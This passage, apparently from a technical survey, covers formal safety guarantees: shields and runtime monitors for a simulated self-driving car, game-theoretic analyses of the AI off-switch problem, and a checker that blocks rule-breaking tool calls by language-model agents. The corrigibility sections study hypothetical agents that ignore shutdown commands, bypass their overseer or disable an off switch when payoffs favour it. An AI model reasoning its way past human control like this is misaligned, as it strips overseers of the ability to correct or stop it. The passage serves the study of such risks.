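| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no safer than one with a 6-step lookahead, because it still missed part of the risk on the 100-step road. In the gravity task, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward, which was close to zero at 200 steps.

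## When the environment does not match its model

The guarantees in the earlier sections all depend on assumptions about the environment. A barrier certificate assumes certain equations of motion, and even a shield that learns probabilities assumes a list of possible transitions.

An engineer can find many of these assumptions by going through the formal statement piece by piece and asking where runs may start, what other agents may do, how things move, how often the controller acts, what it can observe and what its commands do. The engineer can then test each assumption by looking for a run that breaks it.

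The ABZ 2025 conference's case study on highway driving included a written specification for a self-driving car, some trained neural networks, and a simulator, highway-env, that was supposed to follow the specification. Prebet and colleagues proved a control rule safe under the specification, then tried to extend the guarantee to networks driving in the simulator.

### A proof for trips of any length

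Their model has two cars on one straight lane and makes these assumptions:

- Both cars drive forwards at speeds between 0 and V, accelerate at no more than A and brake at no more than B.
- The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, which may be lower than B.
- Its controller knows the exact positions and speeds of both cars and acts at least once every T seconds. The other car can change its acceleration at any moment.
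- Between changes, each car moves with constant acceleration until it stops or reaches top speed.
- At the start, the controlled car can still prevent a crash by braking.

Suppose the controlled car is behind, travelling at speed v, and the front car travels at speed w. The worst the front car can do is brake at B, which stops it after w²/2B metres. The controlled car, braking at b, stops after v²/2b metres. Braking therefore prevents a crash if the gap g between the bumpers satisfies

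g > v²/2b − w²/2B.

This condition, together with g ≥ 0, is the invariant. The control envelope requires the car to brake unless braking after T seconds could still prevent a crash, even if the front car brakes hard the whole time. Prebet and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that the cars then never collide, however long the trip lasts.

The table applies the rule to two cars that both travel at 20 m/s, with A = B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 second, as in the case study.

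| Action for the next second | Gap must exceed, if b = 5 m/s² | Gap must exceed, if b = 3 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0 m | 26.7 m |
| Hold speed | 20 m | 46.7 m |
| Accelerate | 45 m | 86.7 m |

### How the simulator differs

| Assumption in the proof | What happens in the simulator | Does this add runs that the model lacks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Brake" slows the car | It can speed the car up | Yes |
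| Speeds stay between 0 and V | They occasionally leave this range | Yes |
| Motion is continuous | Cars move in short, fixed time steps | Yes |
| Braking may be as weak as b | The car always has full braking power | No |
| The front car may brake hard at any moment | It rarely does | No |
| A run may start wherever braking can still prevent a crash | Runs start from a narrow set of states, some of them too close | Partly |

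The proof does not cover runs in which the simulator does something the model rules out. If the simulator only leaves out behaviour that the model allows, the proof still holds, but a network trained in that simulator may never learn to handle the worst case.

The "brake" problem occurs because the supplied networks raise or lower a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple controller then brings the car to that speed. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network with a different simulator setting, in which the three actions set the acceleration directly. That setting is easy to misuse too. Someone who enters −5, 0 and 5 where the simulator expects a minimum and a maximum gets accelerations between −5 and 0, so the car can never speed up.

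The simulated car always brakes at 5 m/s², although the specification guarantees only b. At 20 m/s, a network can therefore learn that a gap of just over 20 m is enough to hold its speed, but a car with b = 3 m/s² needs 46.7 m. The front cars seldom make emergency stops because they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which was developed to study traffic congestion.

Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator also samples too few of the permitted starting states, because their verifier found many others that led to crashes. Some of the simulator's usual starting states place the car so close to the one in front that the proof doesn't cover them, so the team had to reduce traffic density to get enough valid ones.

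In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues list eleven assumptions beyond those in the specification, which they found by reading the simulator's code and experimenting with it. For example, positions refer to the centres of the cars, so a distance calculation has to subtract a car's length. The controlled car detects only the four nearest cars ahead, up to 200 m away, and this range can be shorter than the safe distance. At the top speed of 40 m/s, a car with b = 3 needs 267 m to stop, so a stationary car could come into view too late for braking to prevent a crash. The two-car proof excludes this case because its controller always knows where the other car is.

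### Counterexamples to the first network

Prebet and colleagues used a verifier to search for states inside the invariant where their new network chose an action that the envelope forbids. It found 14,917 regions of such states in 3.6 hours. They then simulated runs from representative states in these regions. With the usual front car, 538 runs crashed, and braking would have prevented all of these crashes. When the front car made an emergency stop, 3,593 runs crashed. Many counterexamples did not lead to a crash, probably because a forbidden action causes one only if the front car then brakes hard enough and the network doesn't correct itself in time.

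In a separate test, the team ran the network 1,000 times from random starting states inside the invariant. The front car braked hard, and the controlled car could brake only at b. The network crashed in 996 runs, although it had performed flawlessly in the simulator's normal traffic.

The same network had no crashes in this test when the team added either a monitor or a shield. Both check each action with the ModelPlex formula. If the network picks a forbidden action, the monitor brakes, while the shield takes the permitted action that the network ranks highest. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m and b = 3, and the network ranks accelerating first and holding speed second. The formula forbids accelerating but permits holding speed, so the monitor makes the car brake and the shield lets it hold speed.

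Each safeguard raised the average reward in the braking test from 5.44 to 16.47. The shield held the car's speed in 6.3% of time steps, and the monitor never did.

### A retrained network with a perfect test record

The team then trained a second network under harder conditions. At least 80% of the training runs started inside the invariant, and in each control round a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. To make the task easier, the team set b equal to B, so the car always had full braking power. They also used a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size.

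This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate extends up to about 0.4%, but only for starting states drawn the same way. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes with the usual front car and 8,713 with a braking one.

These totals are higher than the first network's, but they don't show that retraining made the network worse. The number of regions depends on how the verifier divides the states, and this search covered traffic with up to five cars instead of two. The search also assumed that, beyond the front car, each car is slower than the one ahead of it. Without this assumption, the front car might hit another car and stop more abruptly than any brakes could stop it.

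The car still crashed in 181 of the cases with the usual front car and 40 with the braking one when the team replaced the network's action with an emergency stop. The proof rules this out, since braking should prevent a crash from every state in the invariant. The cause was the simulator's *Euler method*, which divides time into short steps and approximates the motion in each.

A common form of the method uses the speed at the start of a step for the whole step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s should stop after 40 m, but it stops after 41 m with ten steps per second and after 40.1 m with a hundred. The invariant allows the gap to be arbitrarily close to the limit, so an extra metre can cause a crash. These emergency-stop crashes disappeared with finer time steps. But in almost all of the same cases, the network's own actions still led to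 a crash, so the time step does not explain the network's failures.

### What remains guaranteed after a mismatch

Checking the controller's actions does not show whether the car and the traffic behave as the model predicts, so *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes three monitors for a running system.

- The *model monitor* compares the latest measurements with the previous ones and checks whether the model can explain the change.
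- The *prediction monitor* checks, before the system acts, whether a deviation of limited size could take it out of the invariant before the next decision.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 10 litres, contains 9.6, and has a controller that acts once a second. The envelope permits an inflow of up to 0.4 litres per second. If a faulty valve lets in an extra 0.1, the tank will contain 10.1 litres after one second. The model monitor detects the difference only after the tank has overflowed. A prediction monitor that allows for an error of 0.1 would have limited the chosen inflow to 0.3.

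When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the proof no longer covers what happens next. The system is still safe at that moment if the previous action passed the prediction monitor's check and the deviation stayed within its limit. A fallback action then takes over, but its safety is also guaranteed only if the deviation is limited. Otherwise, Mitsch and Platzer promise only a best effort to reduce the danger. In the highway case the fallback is braking, which is little help if failed brakes caused the mismatch.

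A monitor that expects an exact match will also raise alarms all the time, because sensors are noisy and clocks drift. Mitsch and Platzer recommend including the expected errors in the model, so that only larger deviations trigger the fallback. Frequent alarms after that suggest the model itself needs revision.

Prebet and colleagues encountered this problem with their shield. Its original design restricts a network only while the observed motion fits the model, as Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm does. In early experiments, the simulator's motion differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. They therefore relaxed the check to test only whether the current state lies inside the invariant. They also had to adjust the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

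The relaxed check can miss a fault until it is too late to prevent a crash. Suppose worn brakes slow a car at only 2 m/s² when the model assumes at least 3. The full model monitor could detect this the first time the car brakes, perhaps far from any other vehicle, but the relaxed check uses only positions and speeds. If the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, the shield lets it hold its speed until the gap is 86.7 m or less. With worn brakes the car needs 100 m to stop, so it crashes. The 1,000 crash-free runs are therefore good experimental evidence that the shield works in this simulator, but the proof doesn't cover runs in which the motion departs from the model.

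### Whether the model or the simulator was wrong

Throughout the study, Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and attributed any mismatch to the simulator. They question this choice, since they could have kept the original "brake" action and modeled it differently. They defend the choice by citing the written specification, but note that other projects may not have one.

Whether the model or the simulator should change probably depends on the mismatch. The simulator is clearly wrong about the emergency-stop crashes, because they depend on the time step and real cars don't move in steps. The right meaning of "brake" depends on the car the developer intends to build. If its software works with target speeds, the model and the proof need to change. The specification describes what front cars may do, while the simulator describes roughly what they usually do. A developer needs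 the specification to prove safety and the simulator to estimate everyday performance.

The study compared neither the model nor the simulator with measurements from real cars, so even perfect agreement between the two would not have shown that the proof applies on a real highway.

Other researchers measure the gap and design the controller to tolerate it. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to bound the difference between a mathematical model and a realistic simulator (*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*). They use a finite number of samples but prove the bound holds in every state. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) extend the idea to simulators with random behaviour (*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*). They treat the simulator as the model plus a disturbance whose maximum size depends on the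 state and the action. They then design a controller that, with high confidence, meets its specification despite the disturbance. They test the method on a simulated wheeled robot and a simulated pendulum.

A comparison like this would probably have exposed a "brake" action that speeds the car up. It would be less useful for finding events the simulator leaves out, such as emergency stops by other drivers, and its guarantee still applies only to the simulator.

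### Shields that learn from measurements

Engineers who don't know how well a vehicle's brakes work can assume the worst, but the vehicle will then be slow. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a shield safe for a range of possible values and let it narrow that range while the system runs.

One example is a train that must stop before a certain point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If the strongest brake command is −B, the guaranteed braking rate is B times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ. Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s and B is 1 m/s². If θ is known only to be at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.5 m/s² and the train needs at most 900 m to stop. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most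 0.05, that distance falls to 529 m, and the shield can let the train keep its speed for longer.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield adds up these chances and keeps the total within a fixed limit, for example one in a million for the whole run. If an update would push the total over the limit, the shield skips it and keeps the old bounds, which makes the train slower but not less safe.

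The agent can help decide how to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must not see the measured values when it does. Otherwise it could measure the brakes ten times and keep only the most favourable result. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because its result may have influenced where the train went next.

This method adjusts the numbers in the model but not its form. In the example, θ and φ never change, and the shield only tightens its bounds. If rain made the rails slippery halfway through the trip, the shield would keep using bounds based on the earlier, better braking. Feng and colleagues handle one kind of change in another version, where the slope of the track varies with position. There the shield loosens its bound as the train moves away from where it measured the slope. This requires a known limit on how quickly the slope can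 change.

### Repairing the assumptions

An assumption can also fail in a way that changing the model's numbers cannot fix. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write a shield's assumptions as logical formulas and check them while the system runs. Their main example is a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

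The repair has three steps.

1. When a checker detects the violation, it pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions so that they allow what has just happened.
2. Another program checks whether any controller can still meet all the requirements under the weaker assumptions. If so, it builds a new shield.
3. If not, the learning program weakens the requirements too, and the shield enforces the new ones.

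In the mine, no controller can meet both requirements, so the repaired version requires the pump to run after high water only when there is no methane. Agents with this adaptive shield succeeded in every evaluation run, and agents with a fixed shield that enforced both original requirements failed in every one. But Georgescu and colleagues define success as meeting the repaired requirements, which allow the mine to flood for as long as the methane remains. To guarantee that high water always eventually clears, they had to add the assumption that periods without methane keep recurring and last long enough for pumping.

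Another test of the method used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. During the evaluation, once oxygen dropped below a certain level, it fell twice as fast as the shield assumed. The repaired shield kept the requirement that the submarine never run out of oxygen, but dropped the requirement to reach some of the divers. It met the remaining requirements in every run.

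Weakening a requirement automatically is reasonable when there is a clear order of priority, as with oxygen and divers, but in a real mine a person might prefer to evacuate. The repair at least shows which assumption failed and which requirement changed, so someone can review the decision. However, the checker can detect only events that its formulas describe, so it would miss a danger that none of its variables represent.

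### Repairing a certificate

A new obstacle can invalidate the old safety certificate even when the equations of motion are still correct. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only near the obstacle. The certificate is a neural network, and they first recalculate only its last layer, which requires the least computation and usually took 8 to 15 seconds in their tests. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both for the affected region. Retraining everything from scratch did not succeed within two hours in most cases. When full retraining did succeed, the local repair was 17.3 times faster on average.

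The repair is made only once, while a shield may have to intervene every time the system approaches the obstacle. In 200 runs of one task with three new obstacles, repairs and their checks took a total of 96 seconds of computing time, and every run succeeded. With a shield, the computing time was 573 seconds, the shield intervened 1,354 times, and 97% of the runs succeeded.

The method assumes that sensors identify the new obstacle correctly and that the obstacle does not move. The new guarantee starts only once the repaired certificate has passed its check, which took more than 15 minutes for the first obstacle in the pendulum task. Until then, the system needs other protection. A shield could provide it, since Lv and colleagues consider shields well suited to obstacles that appear only briefly.

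## Guarantees about agents that defer to people

Many AI systems work under a person who can correct them or switch them off. A guarantee about that arrangement needs a model of both the person and the agent's incentives. Engineers can build a stop command that reaches the agent in every state, but a capable agent might disable it. An agent with a fixed goal often has a reason to do so, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would choose to leave its off switch enabled.

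### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a person and an agent, and the agent is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The agent has only a probability distribution over U, but it aims to maximize the person's payoff. It moves first and has three options.

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and leaving the switch in working order. The person then either lets the agent go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

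Suppose U is equally likely to be 12 or −10. Acting at once yields 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the agent defers, the person allows the action only when it is worth 12, so deferring yields 6 on average.

The general proof is almost as short. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so deferring yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least U and at least 0. Taking averages gives

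E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

which means that deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options. If the agent thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, deferring is strictly better. It beats acting by the expected loss that the person prevents (5 in the example) and beats switching off by the expected gain that she allows (6).

Deferring is better even if the agent is nearly sure that the action is good, although the advantage is then small. If the agent is completely sure, deferring is only as good as the best alternative.

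The proof requires the person's choice to depend on U. If something presses the switch at random, as a lightning strike might, deferring is a mixture of acting and switching off, so it cannot have a higher expected value than the better of the two.

### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability q. She allows the good action with probability 1 − q and the bad one with probability q, so deferring yields

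½ · 12(1 − q) − ½ · 10q = 6 − 11q.

Acting at once still yields 1, so it is better once q exceeds 5/11, or about 45%.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend this to other beliefs and other kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average gain if it is, and l its average loss if it isn't. Let r be the probability that the person approves a good action, and s the probability that she rejects a bad one. Acting at once is better than deferring when

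p(1 − r)g > (1 − p)sl.

The left side is the expected gain lost when she rejects good actions, and the right side is the expected loss avoided when she rejects bad ones. (The condition printed in the paper has a sign and a probability wrong. This version follows from the payoffs in its main proof.)

Only wrongly rejecting good actions can give the agent a reason to bypass the person. If the person in the example approves every good action but also approves bad ones with probability q, deferring yields 6 − 5q, which never falls below the 1 that the agent gets by acting alone. The agent therefore has no reason to bypass someone who approves everything, even though such a person doesn't protect anyone. If the person instead rejects every bad action but also rejects good ones with probability q, deferring yields 6 − 6q, and the agent does better by acting alone once q exceeds 5/6.

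The formula assumes that the size of the gain or loss doesn't affect how often the person errs. People probably make more mistakes when little is at stake, and if so, the formula understates the value of deferring.

The agent in the example tolerates many mistakes because it has almost no idea whether the action is good, but a more confident agent tolerates far fewer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant considering booking a hotel whose value to its user is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable user yields 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring yields 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. A bad connection could cause that many errors, and so could a user who isn't honest with herself about what she wants.

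Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If 2% of the user's answers are misleading, deferring yields 39.68. An assistant that heard her answer and then decided for itself would get 40, because it would book regardless of what she said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off, but that theorem only gives the assistant a reason to listen to the user, not to obey her.

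Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly her approval depends on U. As the agent becomes certain, this term vanishes, and any chance of an override makes deferring worse than the alternative. In the paper's example, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

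Making the agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that underrates its own knowledge chooses badly and produces less value for the person.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the agent learn U from choices the person has already made. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices in each. Agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, while an agent that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never did.

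People who label training data usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they can't rank them. They may then pick at random and choose differently the next time, which can look like a mistake even when it isn't one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an agent will conclude that such a person is irrational, which weakens its reason to defer. They recommend letting people answer that the options are incomparable.

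### An agent with a faulty model

The theorem also assumes that the agent's own probabilities and payoffs are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error violates this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game.) An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the agent has a sign error in its reward function and calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

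A faulty agent is still unsure about θ and learns from what the person says. But it prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing she says can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the payoff is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. All the other cases together contribute at most 1.45, so the expected payoff is negative whatever the person does.

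A shutdown command doesn't help if the agent can decide whether to obey it. If engineers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and, if the agent starts on the risky one, shut it down before any harm occurs. The payoff is then 1 with a sound agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the agent can take a route on which the shutdown command doesn't work, a faulty agent will take it, and the expected payoff is negative again.

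Carey also tries compensating the agent for shutdown with the reward it would otherwise have expected. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward, for example by letting the agent use the button for spare parts. Carey concludes that obedience to shutdown should depend on something easier to get right than a whole reward function and prior, such as one small verified module.

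### More rounds and costly questions

In the original game the agent makes one decision, and asking is free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relax both assumptions. ("Corrigible" describes an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The agent correctly concludes that the first action is bad. But the other action might be valuable in the remaining 99 rounds, so the best policy is to ignore the command and propose that action.

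The problem arises partly because the person can only approve the agent's proposal or shut the agent down. Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but keeps the agent running. If a rational person still chooses shutdown, her choice shows that the agent has nothing useful left to do, so it has no reason to stay on.

The other assumption, that asking is free, is harder to repair. If asking lowers the payoff by c in the example with 12 and −10, deferring yields 6 − c, so acting at once is better when c exceeds 5. An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfectly rational person, so any positive c makes it decide without asking.

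Repairs can also conflict. People are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a short one, so Freedman and Gleave suggest asking a person to approve small steps. The person then makes fewer mistakes but has to answer many more questions. A household robot would be safe if it asked before picking up each mug, but it would be nearly useless to its owner.

When Freedman and Gleave's agents disobey, they tend to pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest studying approximate forms of corrigibility, but warn against assuming that a proof in an abstract game will hold for a real system.

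### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) still assumes that the person is rational, that the agent can ask her questions without penalty, and that both receive the same payoff, but it gives each player only part of the relevant information. In one example, the person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields the following payoffs.

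| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always defers, the person doesn't know which code she is approving. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running it is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and deferring only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 3 or −1. The person refuses modern code on version 1.0, which yields 0, and accepts it on version 2.0, which yields 5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible in this game. The optimal agent therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

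Garber and colleagues prove that one condition restores deference. If the person knows everything the agent knows about the situation, some optimal policy always defers, even if she doesn't know everything that matters. An agent that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

Free communication can create this condition. If the agent can first tell the person which code it has, she runs legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0. Always deferring then yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than the agent could get by acting alone on legacy code.

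Giving the person only part of the missing information can make the agent defer less. A second example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the person sees only the first digit of the version, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Then she learns to read the full number. The next table compares the expected payoffs of two policies when she responds as well as she can.

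| What the person sees | Agent always defers | Agent runs type A without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First digit | 1 | 5/6 |
| Full version | 7/6 | 4/3 |

The extra information raises both payoffs, but the second by more. The person can now accept type B code on version 1.1 and reject it on version 1.0. She can best use this ability if the agent asks her only about type B, so the optimal agent stops asking about type A.

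Garber and colleagues similarly prove that an agent may defer less when it has less information or when the person can send fewer messages. In one family of games, letting the agent send one extra message turns an agent that always defers into one that almost never does. Most of these examples are small and artificial, and the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Why refinement does not protect these results

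Strict refinement preserves a proof that no run is bad, because it adds no runs. The claim that deferring is optimal depends on how the payoff of one policy compares with the payoffs of all the others, so removing runs can break it, as can adding them. Suppose a detailed version of the off-switch game removes the person's power to refuse. Every run of this version was also possible in the original game, but deferring now yields 1, the same as acting, so acting is better if asking reduces the payoff at all.

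Adding detail to the game with 12 and −10 can change the optimum in several ways.

| Added detail | Deferring yields | Best alternative yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 1 (act) |
| Asking costs 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 (act) |
| The person chooses at random | 0.5 | 1 (act) |
| The person errs 1% of the time, and the agent can run a free, perfect test of the action | 5.89 | 6 (test, then decide) |

The last row adds a new action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited in this respect, since the person's decision is its only source of information about U. With another source, an agent might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

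A margin gives some protection against changes in payoffs, as it does against rounding errors. Deferring beats the next best option by 5 in the original game, so it stays the best of the three as long as each payoff changes by less than 2.5. But the margin doesn't protect against an action that the model leaves out, because that action could have any payoff. A new observation is just as hard to allow for, because it lets the agent choose a different action for each thing it might see.

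The requirement "the agent never acts without approval" is a safety property, so strict refinement preserves it. But an engineer has to prove it from how the agent works, as with Carey's hard-coded shutdown, because the agent may have an incentive to act without approval.

### Whether the person loses anything

In the file-deletion game, the person is better off when the agent runs legacy code without asking, because she gets 7/4 instead of 1. An agent that stops deferring because it has found a better policy for her seems to be doing its job, and most people would agree in the case of the toddler's car.

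Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove a version of this reply for interactions with many steps. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. She can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and she is overseeing. They show that, under two assumptions, a change towards autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the person. The first assumption is that the game has a *potential*, a single function that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. The potential therefore rises if the agent gains by acting in a state where it used to ask. The person's payoff equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy. The second assumption, roughly that asking is a burden, keeps that term from cancelling the rise.

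A game in which both players receive the same reward always has a potential, so an engineer can satisfy the first assumption by training both sides on one reward. Overman and Bayati treat their assumptions as instructions for the designer. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid containing lava, which its original training had not included. It learned to ask near the lava, its overseer learned to intervene there, and the pair finished without a violation. But the overseer was also a learning program, so the test doesn't show that a person would adapt the same way.

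The reply is correct if the payoffs in the model are the person's real payoffs, but an off switch is most useful when they aren't. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 does damage worth −10, while the agent assumes −1. The agent runs legacy code without asking, and the true expected payoff is (3 − 10 + 0 + 5)/4 = −½. If the agent had always deferred, a person who knew about the damage would have refused on both versions and lost nothing.

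Garber and colleagues accept that their optimal policies maximize the shared payoff by definition, but note that a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. Neth makes a similar point about the agent's prior. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, since the agent would defer anyway. But if people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, which is probably as hard to specify as those preferences.

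### Ranking deference above the task

Recent proposals no longer rely on uncertainty alone and give deference priority over the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet a standard list of corrigibility criteria in every environment in a broad class. These environments include an action that shuts the agent down and one that lets it tamper with its own reward.

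Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. The agent compares its options on a lower score only if they tie on all the higher ones. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file-deletion game it would presumably always defer and accept a payoff of 1, unless it could first tell the person which code it had.

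With this ranking, no change in the task's payoffs can make bypassing the person worthwhile, which removes one way that added detail can change the optimum. New actions remain a problem because the agent has to recognise whether an unfamiliar action counts as deferring or blocks access to the switch.

Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar ranking in their second paper, where obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over the task. They point out that this preference is hard to learn from data because whether the person wants the agent to shut down depends on what she has just told it to do.

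## Proofs about language-model agents and about the world

If engineers cannot rely on an agent's incentives to make it ask for approval, they can put a check between the agent and whatever it acts on. An agent built on a language model acts by sending *tool calls*, requests such as "cancel reservation RES123" that ordinary software carries out. The model is far too large for the verifiers described so far, so nobody can prove which call it will send next. But a small program can compare each call with a rule and block the ones that break it, as a shield does with the actions of a learning agent. The proof then need only cover that program and its rules.

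### Checking a tool call against a rule

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents such a checker for agents that handle airline bookings, retail orders and files. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that the passenger has not flown any part of it. The formula for this rule requires every call that cancels a reservation to come after a call that checked the same reservation and returned "true" (no flights flown). A monitor keeps a list of all calls so far. When the agent proposes a new call, the monitor adds it to the list, evaluates every formula, and blocks the call if it would make any of them false.

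Blocking is enough here because the rule is a safety property, and any violation would happen at the cancellation itself. Blocking can't enforce the rule that an agent must read a file back after writing to it, because an agent breaks that rule by stopping too early, which leaves no call to block. Soteria therefore also has the agent write a plan in a simple language without loops before it acts. An automatic verifier, Dafny, checks that every path through the plan follows all the rules and that no path gets stuck. One sample plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks whether the passenger has already flown.

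He and colleagues tested 207 tasks with each of four language models. With Soteria, the agents never broke a formula, while none of the other methods kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations on any benchmark. The agents also completed more tasks without a violation. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks this way, compared with 56% under the best alternative, though the cost per task rose from about $0.32 without any safeguard to $0.80. On the file tasks, the same model completed only 18.6% with Soteria, compared with 30.2% without safeguards, counting those completed with violations.

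The table shows the percentage of airline tasks without a violation as He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time.

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 74 | 54 |
| Verified plan | 80 | 56 |
| Verified plan built from reusable pieces | 80 | 58 |
| The same, with the monitor | 100 | 100 |

Proofs about plans left many violations, since the model doesn't have to follow its plan and some plans never pass verification. The monitor removed the rest, as expected, because a violation here means a run that breaks one of the formulas, and the monitor blocks every call that would break one. The experiment shows that agents can still finish their work under the monitor, but it doesn't measure how often they broke the airline's policy as a person would read it.

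### From a written policy to a formula

Let P be the set of runs that satisfy the formulas, and I the set of runs that the policy's writers would accept. The monitor is meant to ensure D ⊆ P. The airline also needs P ⊆ I, which nobody can prove outright because I exists only as text and in people's heads.

A second airline formula requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which rules out an invented amount. But Soteria's plan verifier counts any value computed from the lookup as derived from it, so a plan that refunds twice the fare also satisfies this formula. Another formula would have to limit the amount.

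Language models now write the first drafts of such formulas. He et al. then checked the drafts against the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. They still found wrong and missing formulas when they later audited their results.

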